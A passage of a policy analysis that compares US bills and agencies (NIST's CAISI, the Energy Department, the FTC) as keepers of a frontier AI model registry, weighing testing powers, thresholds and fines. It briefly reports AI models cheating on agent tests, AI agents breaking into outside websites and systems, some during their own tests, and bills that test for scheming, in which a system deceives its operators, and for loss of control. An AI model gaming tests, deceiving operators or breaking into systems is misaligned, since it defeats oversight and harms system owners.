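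CAISI's work with industry is voluntary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's duties, which include serving as industry's main contact in the government for testing. The unit makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a duty that fits poorly with running a mandatory registry. Congress has never established the unit in law, so each administration can rewrite these duties.

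The Commerce Department created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and promised that security standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's response, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name. By November 2026 the federal government was using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The unit therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its testing agreements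 predate that change and carry the older name.

### How CAISI tests models

CAISI announced its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for a total of five developers. The new agreements cover evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

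Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the terms also let CAISI test a model after release and let a developer hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon, so testing the finished product mostly shows how well it refuses. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model could do for someone who got around them.

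Under its 2024 rule, BIS would have relied on each company's own test results. CAISI runs tests itself, so it can notice when a company understates a dangerous capability, at least for the five companies that give it access to their models.

CAISI can evaluate open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download and run them. It has assessed two such models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI has also run a joint exercise with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, and agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI that federal offices may buy.

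Much of its other work is on how to test models well. CAISI has written about models that cheat on tests of AI agents, and NIST has published on the statistics of evaluation and on monitoring models after release. In late November, NIST released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. A registry that asks about biological weapons needs an agreed way to measure uplift so that companies' answers can be compared.

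CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, which limits its ability to test for weapons risks. It can test a model's knowledge of pathogens or chemistry, but a test that would itself reveal how to build a weapon has to take place in a classified facility. CAISI has instructions to work with the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on such questions.

The example developer has no agreement with CAISI, so today it could train its model and file nothing for 100 days without breaking any rule that NIST administers. CAISI could ask for information but could not subpoena or fine the company. CAISI could test the model much as a customer would if the company released it, but if the company kept it for its own use, CAISI would probably learn of it only from a news report or an insider. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing"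 under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### Money, staff and directors

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press (AP) reports that this is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies that the institute gets roughly $80 million a year. The AP also calls CAISI "tiny" and reports that staff have left.

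The budget roughly limits the number of staff. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office costs, $10 million would pay for 40 of them and leave nothing for computing power, which is expensive when the work involves running frontier models repeatedly. Current law also limits NIST to 15 experts hired under its special authority for scarce technical skills. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* shows that the unit supplements its hiring by taking guest researchers and working with nonprofits. That is sensible for research, but few guest researchers should have access to a confidential register.

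On BIS's quarterly schedule, 15 companies would send about 60 main reports a year, plus answers to follow-up questions. An office of 40 could read them, but the people able to read them well also run the tests, so without new money each filing would take time from testing.

CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired. The Associated Press says the department hired Burns and fired him within days. Mitchell reports no official reason, but notes that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over the military's use of its models. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became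 acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early November CAISI still had no permanent director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Those reports could embarrass a company. CAISI still publishes guidance, such as the November draft on uplift.

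Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize CAISI's findings or soften them to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the President could bring the unit attention and money. Either way, CAISI's director can change twice in four months and its reporting line can change with an informal request, so it is not yet a safe place for a registry that companies must trust and later administrations must be able to use. Two of the 2026 bills would give CAISI a statute, which could fix much of this.

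### Three bills

Two House proposals, both from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would change CAISI's legal status. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, would put CAISI into law and keep its work voluntary. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft that Obernolte published in June with Lori Trahan, would turn it into something close to a regulator. Warner's bill would leave CAISI unchanged and assign a registry to NIST's director.

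| Bill | Who would receive filings | What NIST or the center could do about a company that files nothing |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The center, from companies that volunteer | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft | The center's director, with copies to state attorneys general who opt in | Refer matters arising from audits to the Attorney General, or order extra audits of a large developer |
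| Warner's bill | NIST's director for registrations, the NSA for the model itself | Notify the Attorney General, but only about a missed NSA review |

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, drops CAISI from the scheme altogether.

### H.R. 9363

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25, 2026. The bill would rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keep it inside NIST, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. The center would close after five years unless Congress renewed it. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" for the center's duties. He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and one to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially hired experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later, according to Roll Call.

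H.R. 9363 would require the center's director to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the AI systems that matter for national or economic security, based on their characteristics and capabilities, and to update it as appropriate. A registry would need such a definition to determine who must file, but the bill would use it only to determine which systems the center may study and test. The bill would also let companies agree to classified evaluations, which would fix the weakness on weapons.

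The text gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the example developer could ignore the center for 100 days or for five years. It also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating an activity using information about it that a company gave the center.

The rule against regulatory use would make it harder to add a registry later. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 and then required companies to register with the center under the same section, BIS and the FTC could read the filings but could not act on them, even if they showed that a company had lied. Congress would have to write an exception for registry filings, and companies would fight it, because the promise not to use the information for regulation makes the voluntary tests attractive.

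The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the center from NIST to another Commerce agency or make it an agency of its own.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The June draft keeps CAISI's name and has the Commerce Secretary establish the center, but doesn't say it must be part of NIST. The center's director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, ten times the current budget and more than the British institute appears to get. It also lets the center charge fees to large developers and removes the limit of 15 special hires. The Secretary could pay them up to the Vice President's salary, which is still far less than AI companies pay their leading researchers.

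The duties would fall on two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has begun or finished training a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue that year was more than $500 million. Both groups would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell the center's director about a serious safety incident within 15 days. Large developers would also have to publish their plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor licensed by the center.

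The first audit would come within a year of the law's passage and another every six months after that. The auditor would send its full report to the director, and the developer would send its own response within 30 days. The director could demand extra audits, see the supporting material on request, and take away an auditor's licence. These provisions would expire after three years, so the director would see about four rounds of audits.

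The draft contains no registry. The director would learn of large developers from their auditors and could find smaller ones by reading the reports on their websites. A smaller developer that trained a model and kept it in-house would not appear anywhere until something went wrong. For large developers, the draft does better than the plan of McKernon and colleagues because it has a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from models used only internally. Adding a registration duty would take little drafting, since the draft already defines the companies and has an official to receive their filings.

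Neither the center nor NIST could fine anyone. The US Attorney General would sue, and any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports could also sue. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

The example developer earned $60 million over three years, and the result depends on when the money came in. If it earned $20 million a year, it is not a frontier developer and owes nothing, even though it spent $2 billion on AI. If it earned $55 million last year, then released its model and published no report for 100 days, the maximum fine is $100 million, which is 10,000 times the fine under the BIS rule. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts spending as well as revenue, so it would cover the company either way. Under a revenue test alone, a well-funded newcomer can train a frontier model without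 being covered because it does not yet have many customers.

The draft also has a flaw that could hinder enforcement. Like H.R. 9363, it bars any government from regulating a company's activity using information the company provided about that activity under the center's list of duties. Under the same list, the director must review audits and refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement. A developer sued over its own response to an audit could argue that the ban protects that response. The drafters probably meant the ban to cover only voluntary testing, and they would need to state that in the text.

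### Warner's registry

Warner's bill is the only one of the three with a registry, and it would change NIST's way of working the least. Within 90 days of enactment, NIST's director would set up a registry of frontier models that are available to the public. A company would have to register its model before putting it on the market, though it could contest the requirement. In the filing, it would attest that it had submitted the model for testing at the National Security Agency. The director would decide what else the registration form must include.

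The NSA would run the testing. At least 21 days before release, the company would have to give the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it. *A Framework for America's AI Future*, from Senator Warner's office, calls this an "NSA-led mandatory pre-deployment testing process". NIST's registry would serve mainly as a check on this process, since the NSA may never have had access to a model sold without an attestation.

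The same document promises a "public registry". Under the bill's text, the registry would list models available to the public, but the text does not specify who may read it. If the registry holds only names and attestations, publishing it would do little harm and would let buyers check a model. But if NIST's director used the open-ended rule-making power to ask for architecture or test results, a public registry would give foreign intelligence services valuable information.

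Warner defines a frontier model as one that performs, or that someone could modify to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. There is no threshold in computing operations. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would decide which capabilities meet the definition. NIST, the Commerce Secretary, the NSA, the Treasury and CISA would each choose members, and the Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would lose their seats if they failed to get top-secret clearance or if the Secretary barred them from classified information. They would also have to abstain from votes that directly benefit their employers.

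Warner's office describes the board as advisory, but in practice its work would largely determine who must register. The bill gives the board 120 days to hold its first meeting and the registry only 90 days to open, so NIST could be taking registrations a month before the board first discusses what a frontier model is. During that month, and probably for much longer, each company would decide for itself whether its model qualifies.

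As a registry law, the bill is weakest in its penalties. The Attorney General enforces the whole section, but its only fine, at least $100,000 a day, is for failing to give the NSA access. A company that gave the NSA access to its model but never registered would face no stated penalty. NIST's duty to notify the Attorney General also covers only the NSA requirement, and the registry provisions give NIST no subpoena power to investigate companies it suspects.

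If the example developer trained its model but never released it, it would have no obligations under Warner's registry. If it released the model without telling anyone and left it on sale for 100 days, the minimum fine would be $10 million, assuming the model met the definition. But before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. A company that did both in time would presumably avoid the fine, even after more than three months of sales.

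### Whether regulation would cost NIST its trust

None of these bills gives NIST the power to punish companies, usually because NIST needs companies to trust it enough to help write its standards. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting about AI accidents and attacks that drew more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Engineers speak openly at such meetings, including about failures, partly because NIST cannot punish their employers for what they say.

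The same applies even more to CAISI. A developer that hands over an unreleased model with the safeguards off is showing the government the worst that its product can do. If the office receiving it could also report the company to a prosecutor, the company's lawyers would want to approve every test and might advise against the agreement. The government would then have a compulsory form instead of voluntary access to the model, which would be worse for assessing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, but the industry might be less supportive if CAISI became an enforcer.

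There are good reasons to doubt that the damage would be so large. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and also sets binding safety standards. That agency has combined testing and regulation for decades. The comparison is imperfect, because the government can buy a car from a dealer without the maker's help. CAISI can likewise test DeepSeek's and Z.ai's open models without the developers' help, and it could still do so if it became a regulator. But it needs developers' goodwill to test closed models before release, and those models matter most for a registry.

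Trust between developers and CAISI is also already strained, for reasons unrelated to regulation. Anthropic signed one of CAISI's first agreements, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department, of which CAISI is part, cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Regardless of who found the weaknesses behind that decision, any developer could conclude that one Commerce office can use what another learns. No statute prevents this today. A company worried about being candid with CAISI has more to fear from that use of its information than from a registry that records when it filed.

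Supporters of a NIST registry can therefore answer that NIST would keep the records and another body would enforce the requirement. Warner's bill and the June draft both divide the work this way and make the Attorney General the enforcer. The FTC, which already sues companies over deceptive statements, could also enforce it. NIST would maintain the form, update the threshold and read the submissions.

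Giving enforcement to another agency protects candor only if the law also limits what NIST passes on to it. A company cares much more about whether its words can end up in a complaint against it than about which agency files the complaint. Such a limit is easy to set for missing filings, because the enforcer needs only the company's name, evidence that it trained a covered model, and the date the filing was due, none of which comes from CAISI's tests.

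False filings are the difficult case. Hadfield and colleagues wanted penalties for deceptive entries, but a prosecutor cannot prove that a company understated a model's capabilities without showing what the model can do. The best evidence would often be CAISI's test results. If the law kept them from the prosecutor, a company could sign a testing agreement, lie on the form and be safe from prosecution. If the law always released them, the lawyers' caution about testing agreements would be justified. A statute could let CAISI hand over test results only after it has found a material falsehood and told the company so. Honest companies would then have little to fear from a bad test.

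The arrangement would also weaken enforcement. NIST would depend on prosecutors who have many larger cases and cannot evaluate models themselves, and without subpoena power it would have little evidence to send them about a company that never filed. BIS already has that power under the Defense Production Act. If Congress wanted NIST to hold the registry, it would need to give NIST similar power, even if others handled all the fines.

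## The Department of Energy and its national laboratories

The main proposal for putting DOE in charge is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. It would let the Secretary of Energy require companies to hand over a frontier model's code, its training data and the model itself, a power NIST lacks. The bill would create a compulsory testing program and does not mention a registry, but DOE could not run the program without keeping some kind of register.

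### What S. 2938 would require

The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It sets no minimum for revenue or spending, so it would cover well-funded newcomers that the Great American AI Act draft misses. It defines a developer broadly, as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including a company that has only taken steps to start the training run. If someone released an open-weight model above the threshold, every company that substantially modified it would become a covered developer, and DOE could have many more covered developers than the 15 companies BIS expected.

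The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution. DOE's testers might be the first to notice that better algorithms had made the threshold outdated, but the department would still have to wait for Congress to change it.

A covered developer would have to participate in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program and give the Secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. That could include code, training data, weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its training and architecture. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting both requirements. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access to the model, so it includes an open release but not in-house use.

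DOE would have 90 days to set the program up. It would offer classified tests of how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", though a weapons laboratory is unlikely to have expertise in labor markets. Where feasible, DOE would also arrange for independent assessors to do classified evaluations, and each developer would get a written report of the results.

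Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. If the program took the full 90 days to open, the Secretary would have about nine months of testing to draw on. The recommendation would cover standards, certification, licensing and automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. DOE would update it every year until the program ended. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

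The bill authorizes no money for any of this.

### Whether DOE could block a release

On paper, the bill does not create a licensing scheme. It contains no safety criteria or passing grade, so a company whose model did badly in every test could still sell it, as long as the company had taken part and handed over what DOE asked for. Early coverage nonetheless described the bill as an approval scheme. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, a developer could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria.

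In practice, S. 2938 could come close to giving DOE a veto over releases. The Secretary decides which materials are necessary, and DOE has no deadline for finishing its tests. A Secretary who disliked a model could keep requesting more data, and the company could not release the model until it had answered. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". His description fits the open-ended power to request information better than it fits the testing rules. A time limit would weaken the veto a good deal. Warner's bill gives the NSA access 21 days before release, and the June 2026 executive order allows up to 30 days. S. 2938 could adopt either limit.

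### What the register would and would not record

DOE would need a list of participating companies and the models they had submitted to know who was allowed to deploy a model. That list would be the registry, and the records behind it could be more detailed than in any other proposal. Under the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, developers would keep the model and the data and submit a description. DOE could hold the weights and the results of tests run by its own staff, so it would not have to trust a company's account of what its model can do.

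The register would be much weaker as a way of finding out which models exist. S. 2938 sets no deadline for developers to identify themselves, so DOE would have to know about a company already in order to ask it for information. Developers would not have to report large computing clusters, name an emergency contact, update their entries on a schedule or report accidents after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has urged lawmakers to pair testing with accident reporting, because testing before release "is not enough". Biometric Update notes that the bill covers such reporting only partly, through DOE's yearly updates to Congress.

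MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, supports the bill but criticizes it for not requiring companies to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The bill's definitions partly address this. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, so DOE could ask about a run in progress if it heard of one. But a company building a model purely for itself could argue that the duties don't apply because the model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Adding a clause that requires notice before any training run above the threshold would close most of the gap.

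### The penalty and the example developer

A developer that broke either duty, or deployed without meeting them, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum.

If the example developer released its model and ignored the program for 100 days, the fine would be at least $100 million. That is 5 percent of the $2 billion it spent on AI and five times its annual revenue of $20 million. It is ten times the minimum under Warner's bill and matches the maximum under the Great American AI Act draft.

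The result is less certain if the company kept the model in-house. The duty to participate applies to every covered developer, but the bill never defines participating, so a company that DOE had never contacted could argue that it had not refused anything. Up to 90 of the 100 days could also pass before there was a program to join. The bill has no transition period, and read literally it would ban sales of covered models from the day it became law until DOE opened the program. A court would probably not read it that way, but the drafters should fix the text rather than rely on that.

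A high minimum fine also makes small mistakes expensive. BIS would have given companies 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. Under S. 2938, a startup that misread a request and took a week to fix it could owe $7 million, and the bill gives DOE no power to reduce the fine. A full year of fines at the minimum would total $365 million, which is only 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $36.5 billion. Biometric Update judged the minimum high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That may be right for a company that objects only to the paperwork, but perhaps not for one that expects to fall behind its competitors by waiting.

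### Senator Blackburn's version

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the same scheme in a much larger draft bill whose title abbreviates to TRUMP AMERICA AI. The operative text of the bill's sixth title is practically identical to that of S. 2938, with the same threshold, materials on request, bar on deployment, minimum fine, and 90-day, 360-day and seven-year periods. Blackburn dropped the opening statement of purposes and moved the definition of AI elsewhere in the bill. Her draft still lacks a notice requirement and leaves the duty to participate undefined.

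The draft also has a title on CAISI and, in a part on legal liability, a public registry of foreign AI developers that is unrelated to DOE's testing. If Congress passed the whole draft, the government would have a public registry of foreign developers, a file on frontier models at DOE, and a separate testing center at NIST.

Blackburn's draft matters mostly because it shows that a senator who named her bill after the President was willing to make testing compulsory and assign it to DOE.

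### What the laboratories would bring

DOE runs 17 national laboratories. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill that never became law, contains the fullest statement of their claims on AI. According to its findings, the laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the department has led the world for decades in building high-performance computers. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has classified computing and the world's foremost data on strategic weapons.

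The bill would have set up an AI risk program to classify the dangers that DOE should look for. These included a model's ability to generate classified information, help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, write malware, deceive its operator, or act on its own against human intentions. An agency keeping a registry would need to understand much the same dangers. The program would have consulted the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, which suggests that DOE was not expected to have all the necessary expertise itself.

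The summary of a related bill, the *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, goes further, describing DOE as having the strongest AI expertise in the government and as the only agency with enough computing power and data to build and test an advanced model. The summary comes from the office of Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. His staff consulted both laboratories while drafting the bill, so the claim deserves some skepticism. Even so, the bill tells NIST to coordinate with DOE in setting up places to test AI systems, some of them classified, rather than putting DOE in charge.

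DOE's strongest claim to the registry is its authority over nuclear secrets. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data", a separate legal category, and DOE makes the rules for handling it. If a test showed that a model could explain how to build a working warhead, the result would contain restricted data, and an office like CAISI, which does only unclassified evaluations, could not keep it in its files. DOE has the cleared staff and secure rooms to handle such results, and scientists who can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

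DOE's claim to expertise in biology is harder to judge. The 2024 bill's example is a DOE model that forecasts how COVID-19 spreads. That work is useful, but it is different from knowing how someone would make a pathogen more dangerous. The department's computers also matter less than its supporters suggest, and the claim that only DOE could test an advanced model was an exaggeration. Building a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but testing one takes far less, and CAISI has been testing them on a budget of $10 million.

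### How much testing DOE does

Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, told the Deseret News that officials in several agencies already assess the risks to nuclear secrets and other highly classified material (KSL, *Can we keep AI from risking national security?*, 2026). But no law establishes a permanent program for this work, and in July 2026 Maloy and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to create one.

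Reps. Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, appears to be a narrower version of S. 2938, limited to the area DOE knows best. It would have the NNSA test advanced models only for nuclear dangers, such as producing restricted data or helping someone obtain a weapon. DOE would report to Congress within a year and run the program for seven years. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the bill would apply only to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. KSL reports that a company could also qualify through the computing power it used. The example developer would be covered on either reading. Unlike S. 2938, the bill includes protections for trade secrets.

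Maloy's military aide, Andrew Caprio, rejected the idea that the bill might slow innovation. He said testing is "not putting guardrails on it" and that Congress can discuss guardrails later. That makes the ATOMIC Act easier to pass but a worse basis for a registry, because records limited to nuclear risks would leave out cyberattacks, self-replication and most of the information McKernon and colleagues wanted.

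Congress has also restricted how the weapons laboratories may spend their AI money. The NNSA may use its AI funds only for its nuclear security missions, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. Other parts of DOE may run a broader AI program. Agencies outside DOE may get help from the weapons laboratories for a national security AI program if they pay the full cost and the help does not disrupt nuclear work.

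This rule affects every candidate for the registry. If CAISI kept the register and borrowed ten laboratory scientists to read the dangerous parts, it would have to pay roughly $250,000 for each, the same figure as for its own specialists, which would use up a quarter of its budget. If DOE kept the register, the people with the best claim to the job would be in the NNSA, but the department would have to put the office outside the NNSA, limit it to nuclear matters, or ask Congress to change the rule.

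### Regulating software companies

DOE does have some experience as a regulator. It sets efficiency standards for appliances and requires manufacturers to certify to the department that their refrigerators and furnaces comply, so it knows how to collect compulsory filings. But any competent laboratory can measure a refrigerator's energy use and compare it with the limit in the standard. S. 2938 has no such standard. DOE would have to decide how much to demand from a handful of rich software companies and how long to delay their products, and then defend those decisions in court.

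The laboratories' scientists are used to working on problems for years, in secret, for a single customer. That could make it harder for them to serve a software company that updates its model every few weeks and would want to know within days whether an update needs more testing. S. 2938 does not define when a modified model becomes a new one. McKernon and colleagues tried to solve this problem by letting developers register families of models.

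Biometric Update says observers find DOE a "pragmatic and provocative" venue. It expects civil-liberties advocates and industry to ask why an energy department, rather than a new independent commission, should control a model's access to the market. The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department but not DOE. The committee's members may well prefer to give the registry to a department they already supervise.

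### The sponsors and their critics

Hawley and Blumenthal presented the bill as a source of facts for Congress. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* quotes a description contrasting the bill with proposals for "a hands-off approach to AI". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill. Brad Carson, its president, said in the group's statement that Congress needs to "get serious about federal oversight" if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building.

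Reason argued that the bill would take time and money that American companies need to keep their lead in AI. It also objected to a clause that directs DOE to develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely. The clause would not let DOE nationalize anything, because Congress would have to act on the options. But DOE would by then have the right to request every leading company's weights, and a company's lawyers could reasonably read the two provisions together.

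Hawley had said on X that he was introducing the bill "to ensure AI works for Americans, not the other way around". That is a reason to have rules for AI, but it does not answer Ball's objection that one office could hold up every release.

The industry has been less hostile to the general idea than the magazine was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, although he did not endorse this bill. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products posed existential risks. Within about a week, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote in a letter that "industry-led evaluations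 are not enough" and cited recent cases of AI agents breaking into public websites and systems.

That is their best argument, because it addresses the alternative the administration prefers. The companies whose models broke into outside systems were already testing them, and in some cases the break-ins happened during the tests. The argument does not show which agency should do the testing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

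### The Genesis Mission

DOE also builds, uses and promotes AI. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led effort to use AI to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs it. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has had to rebut reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission. The department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes the mission as marshalling the nation's resources "to secure technological leadership in the age of artificial intelligence".

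In July 2026 the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the Genesis Mission. By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026). These projects use AI for science. They do not test commercial models for danger, and they compete for the specialists who would do that testing.

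Much of the help comes from the companies that a registry would cover. In October 2026, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Companies also made up the largest group in the 278 teams that won the first awards that summer. The 2024 DOE bill, which Congress did not pass, would have provided the same amount, $2.4 billion, every year for the department's AI program.

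Under S. 2938, DOE would have to fine these partners at least $1 million a day for not complying. OpenAI's pledge equals 200 days of the minimum fine. This conflict of interest could influence even honest officials. An official who wants to hold up a release would know that colleagues depend on the same company's models and computing credits, and that the Secretary answers to the White House for the mission's success. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE, in the 1970s because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

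The conflict also arises from DOE's interest in building its own models. The 2024 bill would have had DOE develop "best-in-class" models, and it described the department's data as an asset for building frontier AI. Under S. 2938, DOE could request the weights, training data and architecture of every leading commercial model. The bill does not limit which DOE staff may see them or forbid the laboratories to learn from them. Federal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but a laboratory can benefit from a secret without disclosing it.

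DOE's defenders can reply that the partnership teaches its staff how the models work, which they would need to know to run a registry, and that a department the companies want to please may get better access than one they fear. Both points are reasonable, but a regulator captured by the companies would make the same arguments.

Congress could try to separate the roles inside the department by giving the registry to the NNSA, which is semi-autonomous and does not report to Gil, while Gil's office ran the mission. But the NNSA also takes part in Genesis through its laboratories, and its AI money is reserved for nuclear security. Any other office in the department would report to the same Secretary. A cleaner division would follow the TEST AI Act, with another agency keeping the registry and the laboratories testing models for it, and would include enough money to pay for the laboratories' time.

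S. 2938 allows for that outcome. The Secretary of Energy's recommendation to Congress, due after 360 days, must include any changes to federal oversight that a permanent system would need, such as a new office in an existing agency or a new agency. The Secretary would therefore be advising Congress on whether DOE should keep the job after less than a year of doing it, while running a mission that depends on the companies DOE was testing.

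## The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC builds no AI models and runs no program that depends on computing credits from AI companies. It deals with those companies mostly by investigating and suing them. That should appeal to anyone worried about the Energy Department's partnerships, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, does not want the job. He said the agency shouldn't "become the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to MLex's *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*. On April 15, 2026, he told lawmakers that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and fraud that relies on AI, Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*.

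Three weeks earlier, three members of the House had proposed giving the FTC a good part of that job.

### What H.R. 8094 would require

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. The bill would cover any company that offers the use of such a model, or services from it, if the model meets one of four tests:

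- more than 10^26 operations in training, including later fine-tuning
- more than 10 million monthly users
- more than 10 million monthly downloads
- strong performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy, consumers, civil rights or public health

The user and download thresholds would cover popular models well below the frontier. The FTC could change these thresholds by rulemaking, whereas under S. 2938 the Energy Secretary would have to wait for Congress to act before changing its thresholds. The FTC bill also covers nonprofits, which the agency normally cannot regulate.

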